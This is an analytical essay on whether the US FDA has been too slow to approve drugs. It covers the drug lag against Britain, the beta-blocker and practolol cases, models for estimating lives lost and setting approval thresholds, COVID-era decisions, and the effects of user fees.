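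GAO did not try to estimate how much of the time the FDA took was excessive. A five-month review is an improvement only if the FDA approves few drugs that it would have rejected after a longer one, and GAO had no evidence on that.

### Did Britain gain by being quicker?

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, tried to answer this question. His main evidence is in a book he wrote with Louis Lasagna, which the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, published in 1975. *Regulation and Drug Development* traced 180 new drugs in nine fields of medicine that reached the United States, Britain or both between 1962 and 1971.

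| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in both countries, but here first | 43 drugs, by 2.8 years on average | 25 drugs, by 2.4 years on average |
| Sold only here at the end of 1971 | 77 drugs | 21 drugs |

The other 14 drugs arrived in both countries in the same year. Some of the drugs missing from the American market were important. Co-trimoxazole, an antibacterial that British specialists ranked first for a serious kidney infection, reached Americans five years late, and the United States was the 106th country to approve it. American doctors did not press for it because most had never heard of it. When Wardell surveyed physicians in Rochester, only seven of 33 in the relevant specialties recognised the name.

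The gap then narrowed somewhat. Wardell (1978), in *The drug lag revisited*, found that the largest medical differences had shrunk. He credited more realistic American regulators, better trials and growing caution in Britain, but could not say how much each contributed. Still, of 82 new drugs that appeared in 1972–76, only 29% reached both countries by the end of the period, and most of the others went on sale only in Britain.

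The drug lag persisted into the early 1990s. A Tufts University study, cited in Henninger's *Drug Lag*, found that 72% of 46 drugs the FDA approved in 1985 and 1986 had been available abroad first, by an average of 5.5 years. Approval of the allergy drug Claritin took 77 months, from 1986 to 1993. GAO's *Many Factors Affected FDA's Approval of Selected "Pipeline" Drugs* (2000) describes how FDA reviewers had settled their questions about tumours in rats and mice by April 1988. A year later the application moved to a new division, which reopened the issue and didn't resolve it until 1992. Experts disagreed about what such tumours meant for humans, so the second look had some basis. But the agency was also short of reviewers, which Congress addressed in 1992 with user fees.

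Wardell concluded that Britain had gained on balance. He accepted that the British suffered more harm from new drugs because they took more of them, but argued in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag* (1974) that new drugs caused only a tiny part of all drug injuries, and that patients who went without them would have taken older drugs, which had their own dangers. In one study of over 6,000 hospital patients, treatment caused 27 deaths, only two of which involved new or recent drugs. However, that study came from North America, and fewer people will die from new drugs where regulators let in fewer of them.

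His most striking example of a benefit was the sleeping pill nitrazepam. It is very hard to die from an overdose of nitrazepam, and Britain had it, or a drug like it, about five years before the United States. Wardell and Lasagna estimated that other sedatives and sleeping pills fatally poisoned at least 3,700 Americans by accident in that time. Nitrazepam had a third of the market in New Zealand, where officials encouraged its use, so Wardell and Lasagna reasoned that an equally vigorous campaign in the United States would have prevented a third of the deaths, or about 1,200. Henninger's account gives all 3,700 as deaths that the delay may have caused. Even the estimate of 1,200 depends on people at risk of an overdose switching as readily as everyone else.

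The case against the British system also includes a wave of asthma deaths among young people in the 1960s, which experts connected with overuse of inhalers. Wardell and Lasagna did not count these deaths because the drugs involved were mostly old ones, and they blamed poor monitoring instead. But according to one theory, the cause was an especially strong version of an old drug, and that version was never sold in the United States. Excluding the deaths therefore makes Britain's record look better.

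Wardell's conclusion is plausible for the drugs he studied, and his counts leave little doubt that the lag was real. His claim that Britain gained overall is less certain. He acknowledged that he could not measure the total benefit of new drugs, and he published the claim in 1974, just as British doctors were discovering that one of the new drugs was damaging patients' eyes.

### The beta-blockers

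That drug was practolol, one of the beta-blockers, which slow the heart and reduce its workload by blocking the effects of adrenaline. Critics of the FDA cite beta-blockers more than any other group of drugs, often claiming that delaying them led to at least 10,000 American deaths a year. Accounts differ even on when the delay took place. Propranolol, the first important beta-blocker, was on the American market by 1968, but Henninger writes that beta-blockers were available in Europe in 1967 and not in the United States until 1976. Much of the confusion arises because the FDA approves a drug for particular uses, and beta-blockers have at least four.

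| Year | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Propranolol goes on sale in Britain, where doctors come to use it for angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) and high blood pressure | |
| 1968 | | Propranolol goes on sale, but only for certain heart-rhythm disorders and two rarer conditions |
| 1970 | Practolol goes on sale in Britain | |
| 1973 | | The FDA approves propranolol for angina (Wardell later gave the year as 1974) |
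| 1974–76 | British doctors link practolol to serious injuries; its maker restricts it in 1975 and withdraws the tablets in 1976 | The FDA never approves practolol |
| 1976 | Sweden has by now approved alprenolol to prevent deaths after heart attacks | The FDA approves propranolol for high blood pressure |
| 1978 | | Metoprolol goes on sale |
| 1981 | Norwegian and Swedish trials find fewer deaths among heart attack patients on timolol and metoprolol | The FDA approves timolol for heart attack survivors in November |
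| 1982 | | A large American trial finds the same for propranolol |

The FDA's record is worst on angina and high blood pressure. Wardell and Lasagna called the evidence for propranolol in both conditions unequivocal. British specialists told them that about a fifth of their angina patients on beta-blockers would have a worse outlook without the drugs. Propranolol was approved for angina eight years later in the United States than in Britain, and for high blood pressure about eleven years later. American doctors could legally prescribe it for these conditions from 1968, which reduced the effect of the delay, but they did so without instructions from the manufacturer and at greater risk of a malpractice suit.

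The FDA was also slow to allow newer beta-blockers. It temporarily stopped large trials of every beta-blocker except propranolol because they were suspected of causing tumours in one strain of mouse. Regulators in other countries did not fully accept the evidence, and patients there kept taking the drugs.

The claim about 10,000 lives concerns a different use, preventing deaths after a heart attack. It goes back to Wardell's 1979 magazine article, *More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, in which he estimated that practolol would save at least that many Americans a year if doctors used it optimally. He did not show how he reached the number.

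Practolol was an unfortunate choice. Unlike propranolol, it was suitable for heart patients who also had asthma or bronchitis. More than 250,000 people had taken it for at least a year, according to a member of Parliament quoted in Hansard (1976). In 1974 specialists noticed that some of them had developed rashes and dry, scarred eyes. Wright (1975), in *Untoward effects associated with practolol administration*, described 27 such patients, three of whom had suffered profound loss of sight. Other people taking the drug developed an unusual form of peritonitis that blocked the intestine. By November 1977 the British regulator had received about 1,620 reports of suspected reactions, including 25 deaths, though a minister cautioned in Hansard (1978) that the drug might not have caused all of them. By mid-1980 the manufacturer, ICI, had compensated some 1,300 people for permanent injury, according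 to Hansard (1981).

The historians Abraham and Davis argue in *Testing times* (2006) that practolol shows British drug control remained weaker after thalidomide than the public believed. But neither the animal studies nor the trials before approval had predicted the injuries. Even a long-term animal study that was still running when the injuries came to light found nothing similar. Americans escaped because the FDA was holding back the newer beta-blockers over a different worry, the mouse tumours. A slow regulator can protect people from dangers it has not thought of, because patients in other countries are harmed first. The episode also weakens Wardell's argument that Britain could safely approve drugs quickly because it monitored them so well afterwards, since it took four years for anyone to warn of the injuries.

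Wardell knew about the injuries when he wrote in 1979, but maintained that they were small compared with the lives saved. He may have been right. If 1,300 of 250,000 long-term users were permanently injured, the rate was about five per thousand, though the true rate was probably higher because not everyone injured would have made a claim. Later trials of beta-blockers suggest that they prevent about 20 deaths for every thousand heart attack survivors treated. But propranolol could provide much the same protection without these injuries, and it was already sold in the United States.

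### Counting the lives

Estimates of the lives lost to a delay nearly all use the same calculation, whether or not they spell it out:

lives lost = patients per year × absolute risk reduction × uptake × years of delay

The absolute risk reduction is the share of patients whose lives the drug would save. Uptake is the share of eligible patients who would have received it. Advocates often leave out uptake, which amounts to assuming it is 100%.

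*TPA Foot-Dragging Costs 30 Lives a Day*, by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, estimated how many lives could be saved by drugs that dissolve the clots behind heart attacks. Each year, 700,000 Americans were admitted to hospital with a heart attack, and 9% of them died there. An Italian trial had found that a clot-dissolving drug called streptokinase cut deaths by 18%, so the institute calculated that the drug would save over 11,000 lives a year. It then assumed that a newer drug, TPA, would save another 11,000 because it reopened arteries twice as fast. But in 1989, when clot-dissolving drugs were on the market, only about 20% of the patients who could benefit received them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Approves Drug That Quickly Dissolves Clots After Heart Attack* (1989). At that uptake, streptokinase would have saved about 2,300 lives a year.

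For beta-blockers, the best estimate of the risk reduction comes from an overview of 16 long-term trials by Salim Yusuf and colleagues. *Beta Blocker Use After Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that the drugs reduced the risk of death over one to three years from 10% to about 8%, which means they saved about two patients in every hundred. If all 500,000 patients took the drug, it would save about 10,000 lives a year, so Wardell's figure is reasonable as a maximum.

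The length of the delay is harder to settle, because it depends on when trials first showed that the drugs save lives. Before then, nobody could know that heart attack survivors should take them, so it would be unfair to blame the FDA for those earlier deaths. In 1974, small Swedish trials of alprenolol reported fewer sudden deaths, and in 1975 a much larger trial of practolol also suggested a benefit. The convincing results came in 1981 and 1982. *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Myocardial Infarction* lists a Norwegian trial of timolol in 1,884 patients, in which deaths fell by at least 30%; a Swedish trial of metoprolol, in which they fell by 36% over three months; and the American trial of propranolol in 3,837 patients, in which they fell by 26%. The Norwegian results appeared in April 1981, and the FDA approved timolol for this use about seven months later.

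| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients per year | 400,000 | 590,000 |
| Absolute risk reduction | 2 in 100 | 2 in 100 |
| Uptake | 20% | 100% |
| Years of delay | 0.6 (from the Norwegian trial) | 6 (from the practolol trial) |
| **Lives lost** | **about 1,000** | **about 71,000** |

The low number of patients is the bottom of the Los Angeles Times's range for clot-dissolving drugs. The high number is 92% of the patients left after subtracting those who died in hospital from the 700,000 hospital admissions. UCSF's *Wider Use of Beta-Blockers After Heart Attacks Could Save Thousands of Lives* (2000) gives 92% as the share who were eligible.

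The two totals differ by a factor of about 70, almost entirely because they assume different uptake and starting dates. The high uptake is unrealistic. As UCSF's title implies, many survivors were still not taking beta-blockers in 2000, nearly two decades after the FDA approved them for this purpose. The formula should also count only the extra patients whom formal approval would have reached, because any American doctor persuaded by the early trials could already prescribe propranolol. With 500,000 patients and 20% uptake, each year of delay led to about 2,000 deaths. The total is then roughly 1,000 if the proof dates from 1981, and 12,000 if it dates from 1975. The later date is easier to defend, because the practolol trial tested a drug that was about to leave the market, and the alprenolol trials were small.

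Estimates of lives lost to a delay also have to use data from the period of the delay. *Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications* reports that beta-blockers no longer reduced deaths in trials where most patients had their blocked arteries reopened, which is now the usual treatment. Few patients had such treatment in the 1970s, so this finding does not excuse a delay then, but it shows how quickly a figure for lives lost per year can go out of date.

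A regulator can also delay the research that would prove a drug works, and the formula misses this delay if it starts counting only once the proof exists. According to Wardell, the drug firm Squibb wanted to test in 1969 whether aspirin prevents repeat heart attacks. An FDA reviewer asked for animal studies and the world's entire literature on aspirin, and the firm gave up. The National Institutes of Health began a $16 million trial of the same question five years later. Wardell was a committed critic of the FDA and gives only one side of the story. If his account is accurate, obstructing the study may have done more harm than a slow review of its results would have, because aspirin was cheap, familiar and already in most homes.

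### COVID-19: slow tests and fast vaccines

In February 2020, the FDA's emergency use authorisation process delayed coronavirus tests by weeks, and the delay did harm almost immediately. These authorisations are meant to speed up access in an emergency by letting people use an unapproved product if it may be effective and its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks.

Hospital and university laboratories often design their own tests, and the FDA had generally not reviewed them. Once the government declared an emergency, the FDA required laboratories to get authorisation before using their own coronavirus tests on patients. On 4 February it authorised a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The CDC sent kits to state laboratories, many of which found within days that the test did not work properly. Other laboratories had working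 tests or could have made them, but could not use them for diagnosis until the FDA authorised them. On 29 February the FDA changed its policy and let qualified laboratories start testing before they applied for authorisation. By then South Korea had tested tens of thousands of people and the United States only a few thousand, while the virus spread undetected in several American cities.

The CDC was to blame for the faulty kits and for restricting tests to a narrow group of patients, and shortages of swabs and chemicals would have limited testing anyway. But the FDA's rule left the country with a single supplier, so the CDC's manufacturing error held back testing nationwide. Nobody knows how many deaths this caused, because a test saves lives only if people act on the result, and it is unclear what officials would have done with better information in February.

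The FDA then made the opposite mistake with antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection. In March it let firms sell them without authorisation. Many inaccurate tests reached the market, and in May the agency began to require authorisation.

The FDA demanded much more evidence for Covid vaccines and still moved quickly. It wanted a large randomised trial and about two months of safety data after the last dose for at least half of the participants. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial, with more than 40,000 people, in late July 2020 and applied for authorisation on 20 November. The FDA granted it three weeks later, on 11 December, nine days after Britain had authorised the vaccine. Moderna's application took 18 days. The FDA could work this fast because it had told the firms in advance what it wanted, had seen much of the data before they applied, and had put other work aside.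 Wardell had proposed much the same thing for ordinary drugs in 1979, arguing that if reviewers read results as they came in, they could finish within six weeks of the formal application.

The strict requirement made more sense for the vaccines than for the laboratory tests. Officials planned to vaccinate hundreds of millions of healthy people, and only a large trial could show whether the vaccines worked. The virus was so common by the autumn that the trials produced an answer within months. A laboratory can check a diagnostic test in days against samples known to contain the virus, and can stop using the test if it fails. Requiring permission first added little safety for the tests, at a time when infections were doubling every few days.

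## Why might a drug regulator be too cautious?

A common explanation for long delays is that FDA officials suffer more for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one. When a bad drug reaches the market, its victims can be identified, and journalists and members of Congress can ask who approved it. People also die because good drugs arrive late, but nobody can tell which patients would have lived. However many people died because beta-blockers arrived late, no family could know that the drug would have saved their father. In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), the economist Alex Tabarrok writes that such patients lie in an "invisible graveyard". On this argument, officials who want to avoid trouble will ask for more evidence than is good for patients.

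Henry Miller, who spent about 15 years at the FDA, describes the same incentive in *Drug Kingpin* (2010). He writes that approving a harmful product can end a career, while keeping a good one from patients is "usually a nonevent". Rewards also favor caution. President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey a medal for holding back thalidomide, but a reviewer probably wouldn't get one for approving a good drug on time.

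Miller is a critic of the agency, but serving officials said similar things. They told GAO that congressional hearings in the late 1960s and early 1970s had made the FDA "very cautious and conservative" and led it to demand more detail from firms. In June 1979 the FDA's commissioner told a House subcommittee that lawsuits, petitions, open meetings and aggressive hearings all worked against quick approvals. He still thought them healthy because they helped the public understand the benefits and risks of drugs.

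European regulators worked under less scrutiny than the FDA. They rarely had to appear before their parliaments, and expert committees shared the responsibility for decisions. The head of the FDA's drug bureau said that his agency was more deliberate because it bore the full responsibility. This supports the incentive argument only weakly, because Sweden, where the law let an expert committee make the decision, took longer than the United States to approve the important drugs GAO studied. The FDA also had a motive to blame Congress, which was accusing it of slowness.

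### Blame from both directions

Officials could also get into trouble for opposing drugs. In August 1974 Senator Edward Kennedy opened hearings by reporting two opposite complaints about the FDA: that it deprived Americans of good treatments and that it let unsafe and useless drugs through. Eleven current and former FDA employees then testified under subpoena. According to the US Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1974), Kennedy said that all eleven had opposed drugs and that the agency had then moved them out of their areas of expertise.

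One of the eleven was John Nestor, a children's heart specialist. Time magazine reported that about a decade earlier he had told another Senate subcommittee that the FDA had approved at least three drugs without enough evidence of safety. By 1974, according to Kennedy, Nestor was saying that he had not done three months' work in two years. Commissioner Schmidt replied that transfers could reflect the agency's needs or an employee's poor work, and promised to investigate. The testimony does not prove that the FDA punished these reviewers for their decisions. But if the reviewers were right, managers inside the agency wanted approvals even though outsiders blamed the agency for them.

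The political pressure also changed over time. By 1980 FDA officials thought that Congress now favoured more approvals, and a House subcommittee had requested GAO's report on delays. The officials said that scrutiny slowed them down whether it pushed for approvals or for caution, because it made them document more. After Congress introduced user fees in 1992, the consumer group Public Citizen called for FDA medical officers to be better protected from pressure by the industry, Congress and their own superiors. The asymmetry of blame is real, but its strength depends on who is watching the agency and what they want.

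### A reputation to protect

Carpenter instead attributes the FDA's caution to concern for its reputation with several audiences, including Congress, the courts, doctors, patients and drug firms. These audiences care whether the FDA makes the right decisions, has the expertise, follows proper procedures and treats people decently. "Reputation turns out to be a very big incentive for agencies," he told Harvard Magazine in *Prescription for Error?* An agency that values its reputation will fear blame for a harmful drug, but it will also dislike looking slow or heartless.

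Some of the resulting caution may be good for patients. Carpenter argued in *Daniel Carpenter on Smart Regulation* (Conversations with Tyler, 2021) that patients often cannot tell whether a drug cured them, so its value depends partly on their trust in the process behind it. His example was eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. The FDA approved it over the objections of its advisory committee and the responsible division director, and many insurers then refused to pay for it because they did not know whether it worked.

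Carpenter made a similar argument about Covid vaccines. In two surveys from the summer of 2020, the share of Americans willing to be vaccinated fell by 10 to 15 percentage points while the FDA was under heavy pressure to rush out Covid treatments. He thought that approving a vaccine that May or June, before the main trial had reported, would have led tens of millions of people to refuse it. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, objected that Britain had approved vaccines sooner and had little trouble persuading people to take them. Carpenter answered that the British trust their National Health Service. His examples are good evidence against approving products before the data arrive, but much weaker evidence for extra weeks of review afterward. He also accepted that the FDA had plausibly been too slow on coronavirus tests.

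The economist Robin Hanson's more basic objection, in *Regulator Status*, is that the FDA became famous for its scientific prestige, not for balancing the costs and benefits of regulation well. Doctors and foreign regulators could admire its rigorous trials even if it demanded too many. Carpenter's theory may therefore explain the FDA's caution without showing that this level of caution is right.

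### The value of waiting

A better justification for caution is that approvals are hard to reverse. In 1980 a drug could stay on the American market indefinitely unless the FDA had definitive evidence that it was unsafe or ineffective, and the agency could not remove it quickly if the firm contested the removal. Norway could withdraw a drug at once. In four of the eight European countries GAO visited, approvals expired after five years, and the head of the FDA's drug bureau said a similar limit would make his decisions much easier.

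Suppose a drug has an 80% chance of working. It produces 100 units of health a year if it works and destroys 100 a year if it does not. Doctors will use it for ten years if it stays on the market, and a one-year trial would settle whether it works.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected health gain |
|---|---|---|
| Approve now, with no way back | 10 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100) | 600 |
| Wait a year, then approve only if it works | 9 × 0.8 × 100 | 720 |
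| Approve now, and withdraw after a year if it fails | (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100) + 9 × 0.8 × 100 | 780 |

Approving the drug now would do good on average, but waiting for the trial results would do more good if approval is permanent. If the FDA can easily withdraw the drug, it should approve it at once. This works only if someone still runs the trial after approval, and Carpenter doubts that firms would once they could sell the drug.

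### When patients organise

Delay in approving a drug is more visible when the people it harms know who they are. People with epilepsy know their diagnosis, can learn that a drug is on sale abroad, and can join a group that campaigns for it. Sodium valproate, an epilepsy drug, was available in Switzerland about six years before it reached Americans. According to FDA officials, the Epilepsy Foundation of America influenced the agency to make the manufacturer apply for approval, and raised the drug's priority after the manufacturer applied. In 1980, this was the only case the officials could name of strong pressure from consumer groups over a new drug.

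AIDS activists later put much more pressure on the FDA. In October 1988 they blockaded its headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The agency had begun preparing rules to get drugs for life-threatening illnesses to patients faster before the protest, and it published them later that month.

Organised patients can offset officials' fear of blame by pressing for approval, but only for some diseases. A healthy man who will have a heart attack next year has no reason to join a patients' group today, and nobody campaigns for a drug that no firm has developed. The pressure to approve is therefore not always strongest where a new drug would do the most good.

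### How sure should the FDA be?

"If thalidomide cured leukemia, it would be on the market today," an FDA lawyer told Seidman. As a sedative, it offered far too little benefit to justify the harm. By the same reasoning, a regulator should approve a drug when its benefits justify its harms.

Let *p* be the probability that a drug works. *B* is the health a patient gains from a working drug, after subtracting side effects, and *H* is the health a patient loses by taking a useless one. If the FDA approves the drug, the expected gain is *pB* and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*H*. If it refuses, patients get neither. Approval is right when

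*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

Two hypothetical drugs each have a 50% chance of working and side effects that take ten days of healthy life from the average patient. One treats a deadly cancer and adds 100 days if it works. The other treats a mild skin complaint and gives relief worth 12 days if it works.

| | Deadly cancer | Mild skin complaint |
|---|---|---|
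| *B*, net gain if the drug works | 90 days | 2 days |
| *H*, loss if it does not | 10 days | 10 days |
| Expected gain, *pB* | 45 days | 1 day |
| Expected loss, (1 − *p*)*H* | 5 days | 5 days |
| Lowest *p* that justifies approval | 10% | 83% |
| Decision at *p* = 50% | Approve | Refuse |

The FDA should therefore accept much weaker evidence for the cancer drug. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) accept that the agency weighs risks against benefits, but argue that strong psychological biases distort the result. The rule also treats all patients alike, although a drug may help some and harm others. Wardell and Lasagna thought doctors should decide for each patient.

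Trials do not measure *p* directly. The usual one chance in 40, or 2.5%, is the chance that a useless drug passes a trial, not the chance that a drug is useless if it passes. Suppose firms test 100 drugs, half of which work, in trials that detect 90% of working drugs. About 45 working drugs and one useless one will pass, so a drug that passes has a 97% chance of working. If only ten of the 100 work, nine working drugs and about two useless ones will pass, and a drug that passes has only an 80% chance of working. That is more than enough for the cancer drug but slightly too low for the skin drug. How strict a trial should be therefore depends on both the disease and how promising the drug looked beforehand.

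### Different error rates for different diseases

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, applied this reasoning to 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) sets out the method. They looked for the trial size and the pass mark that minimise the expected harm to patients:

expected harm = ½ × (*Nc*₁*α* + *nc*₁) + ½ × (*Nc*₂*β* + *nγNc*₂)

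The first bracket covers drugs that do not work, and the second covers drugs that do. In the model, a drug has a 50% chance of working, so each bracket gets a weight of one half.

- *N* is the number of people with the disease, and *n* is the number of patients in each half of the trial.
- *α* is the chance of approving a useless drug, and *β* is the chance of rejecting a working one.
- *c*₁ is the harm to each patient from a useless drug with side effects. The model sets it at 0.07 for every drug, based on national data on injuries from medical treatment.
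- *c*₂ is the harm to each patient from missing a working drug. The model sets it equal to the severity of the disease, from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death, using national figures on deaths and disability.
- *γ* is 0.00004, and represents the harm from delaying a working drug to recruit more trial patients.

At the best pass mark, a drug that only just passes also just satisfies the approval rule. For pancreatic cancer this requires a probability of 0.07 / (0.71 + 0.07), or about 9%, that the drug works. For prostate cancer it requires about 58%. The 2015 version gives these results:

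| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Best chance of passing a useless drug (*α*) | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

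In the final version, the best rate is 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. In the 2015 version, the usual 2.5% is too strict by this measure for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five. The FDA has four programmes for speeding up drugs for serious diseases, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no mention of different statistical thresholds in the programmes' published descriptions.

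The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the best error rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. But only about 25–30% of drugs that enter phase 3 move on, so 50% is probably too optimistic. With a 30% chance, the best error rate is about 11% under the same equations.

The model also treats every working drug as a cure, so it counts the entire burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting one. Many cancer drugs add only a few months of life. If a working drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the best error rate would be just under 4%, close to the current standard.

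Other assumptions make the FDA look less cautious than it is. The comparison uses the error rate for a single trial, but when the agency requires two successful trials, its standard is too strict even for prostate cancer. Tabarrok adds that the model treats the supply of new drugs as fixed, although expensive trials discourage firms from developing them.

For 22 of the 25 diseases, the best trial under the model would have more patients than a conventional trial with a 90% chance of detecting a working drug. In most cases, it would collect more data and use a lower threshold for approval. Larger trials can therefore be worthwhile if the FDA judges their results sensibly, although Miller treats the growing number of trials and patients in drug applications as a sign of excessive caution.

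The case for accepting more uncertainty about drugs for deadlier diseases is strong, even if the right percentages are unknown. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients, doctors and others should estimate how much harm each kind of error does, and that the FDA should keep the final decision. By March 2026 the agency had drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence about the drug. In *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), one statistician approved of how the guidance treats that earlier evidence as information instead of subjective belief.

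### Excessive caution or justified waiting?

The most direct test of whether the FDA is too cautious would be to follow every drug that other countries approved while the FDA was waiting, and compare the harm Americans avoided with the benefits they missed. It would have to include ordinary drugs as well as famous successes and disasters such as practolol.

Researchers could also check how often the extra evidence changed the FDA's decision. If the agency nearly always approved drugs on the same terms after asking for another trial, the wait probably achieved little, unless the rare refusals prevented very serious harm.

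Drugs that barely passed are more useful than the average approved drug for judging whether the FDA is too cautious. Under the approval rule, a borderline drug's expected benefit should roughly equal its expected harm. If borderline drugs turn out to do far more good than harm, the FDA is rejecting others that would also help patients. A good average safety record is not evidence against this, because an agency can achieve one by approving very few drugs.

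Fear of blame and the value of waiting also predict different behaviour. If officials wait because approvals are hard to undo, they should approve drugs faster once they gain the power to restrict or withdraw them. If they mainly fear blame, a scandal over one drug should slow the approval of unrelated drugs, even though the risks of those drugs have not changed.

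## Did industry fees and review deadlines end the delays?

Before 1992 the FDA lost little by being slow. The 180-day limit had no force, and officials who feared blame for a bad drug could always ask for more data. That year, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act gave the agency a reason to hurry. Drug firms pay the FDA fees, which it uses to hire reviewers, and in return it commits to act on most applications by a set date. The FDA faces no legal penalty for missing a date, but its power to collect the fees expires every five years, and Congress considers the agency's punctuality when deciding whether to renew it.

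### What the fees pay for

In fiscal 2025 a firm paid $4.3 million to submit an application with clinical data and just over $400,000 for the annual fee on approved products, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The annual fees bring in about 80% of fee revenue. FDA (2026) told patient and consumer groups that firms pay nothing for at least half of all applications because of waivers and exemptions. The agency can spend the fees on reviewing applications and plans for human trials, meeting with firms, monitoring safety after approval, and policy work.

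In 2008, industry fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs. By the early 2020s, according to the agency's budget summaries, they covered about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs, including generics. Fees of all kinds, including those on medical devices, now supply about half of the agency's total budget.

The FDA's goal date for deciding on a novel drug is 12 months after the firm applies, or eight months if the FDA has given the drug priority. Both totals include a 60-day filing period. Other applications, such as one for a new dosage form, don't get this extra time, so their goal dates come two months sooner. The FDA aims to meet the goal date in 90% of cases, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*, and it can add three months if the firm submits major new data during the review. The first fee agreement allowed 12 months for a standard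 application. The FDA later cut this to ten, but adding the filing period has since brought the total for novel drugs back to 12.

The FDA meets a goal date by deciding on time, even if it refuses the drug. In recent years, about 30% of applications have ended their first review with a complete response letter, the FDA's form of refusal, though firms fix many of these applications and win approval later. When FDA staff examined 150 of these letters, about 95% cited problems with clinical evidence, product quality or inspections. The statistics on punctuality don't include the wait for an extra round of review, which patient groups told the agency can mean irreversible decline for someone with a progressive disease.

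The FDA negotiates the goals for each five-year period with the industry's trade associations, then sends them to Congress in a "commitment letter" with the proposed renewal. By law it must also consult patients, doctors and academic experts. For the renewal due in 2027, FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists 57 sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with everyone else. Some critics think these negotiations give the industry a way to influence the FDA. At a meeting in April 2026, participants complained that the draft agreement had no public health measures to show whether the fees were producing safer drugs faster (FDA, 2026).

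### Review times were already falling

The first good evidence on the act comes from GAO, which followed applications that firms submitted from 1987 on. Hamilton (1996) presented the results to a Senate committee.

| Year of application | Average months to approval | Share approved within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 33 | 23% |
| 1988 | 30 | 27% |
| 1989 | 25 | 31% |
| 1990 | 25 | 29% |
| 1991 | 21 | 36% |
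| 1992 | 19 | 39% |

Congress passed the act in October 1992, and the FDA needed years to collect the fees and to hire and train reviewers. So the average time had already fallen by about a third, to 21 months, for applications that reached the FDA before the act passed. The fees may have sped up the last stages of some of these reviews, since many 1992 applications were still pending in 1994. The averages also slightly understate the times for later years, because GAO stopped counting in May 1995 and missed the slowest approvals. The share approved within two years also rose, and the cutoff does not affect that measure. Hamilton did not try to establish why reviews got faster.

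Accounts that credit the fees with the entire improvement are therefore wrong. Novel drugs that the FDA approved in 1994 had taken only about 20 months. One widely reported comparison makes the deadlines look responsible for the fall because it compares only 1991, when the average was 33 months, with 2001, when it was 19. Reviews now take about a year. On these figures, roughly two-thirds of the fall from 33 months to 12 appears in applications submitted by the end of 1992. This estimate is rough, because GAO's averages cover all new drug applications and the recent figures cover mainly novel drugs.

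However, the earlier trend could not have continued for long without the fees, because average times were falling by almost three months a year and would have reached zero by about 1999. Nobody knows where they would have levelled off. The fees and goal dates probably brought the last several months of the reduction and made review times predictable, which they had never been. In GAO's data, approvals took anywhere from two to 96 months.

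The gap with Britain had also closed by then. Britain's whole licensing process took a median of 30 months for new drugs in the year to September 1994, and the FDA took 18 months for the novel drugs it approved in 1994. The average of 56 working days that British regulators reported covered only their initial assessment, after which an expert committee examined the application and nearly always rejected it or asked for changes.

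The drug lag that Wardell documented has largely reversed, at least for drugs whose makers want to sell them in America, and the FDA now usually approves drugs before Europe does. *Regulatory Review of New Therapeutic Agents* (Downing, Zhang and Ross, 2017) compared approvals from 2011 to 2015 and found a median review time of 306 days at the FDA and 383 at the European Medicines Agency. Firms also tend to apply first in the United States, where they earn the most, so faster review is not the only reason American approval comes first. In July 2025, however, only one of the six novel drugs with FDA goal dates was seeking its first approval anywhere. Pink Sheet's *User Fee Goal Dates* page described this as a departure from the FDA's "usual position" as the first regulator to approve.

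### Was the extra speed worth it?

The economist Tomas Philipson and three co-authors estimated the value of faster approvals in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008). They reasoned that faster approval lets people benefit from a drug sooner. If a drug is worth $500 million a year to its buyers and maker combined, approving it six months earlier is worth about $250 million. They estimated these values from drug sales and concluded that the act had produced gains of $14–31 billion. They converted this into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, at $100,000 per year.

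They compared this with the harm from every drug that firms submitted under the first two fee agreements and later withdrew for safety reasons. Those drugs caused the loss of at most 56,000 years of life. They called this figure an extreme upper bound because the FDA would have approved many of the same drugs under the old system.

Their conclusion would hold even if the act caused only half the benefit they credited to it, because the gain would still be 70,000 to 155,000 life-years, more than the highest estimate of the loss. But the losses are injuries and deaths, while the gains are measured by what people paid or would have paid for drugs. Those amounts represent health only if buyers knew what the drugs were worth, the same assumption that weakened Peltzman's study of the 1962 law. The highest estimate of the loss also covers only withdrawn drugs, though a drug that stayed on the market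 with a new warning may have hurt many people before doctors learned of the danger.

### Approvals just before the deadline

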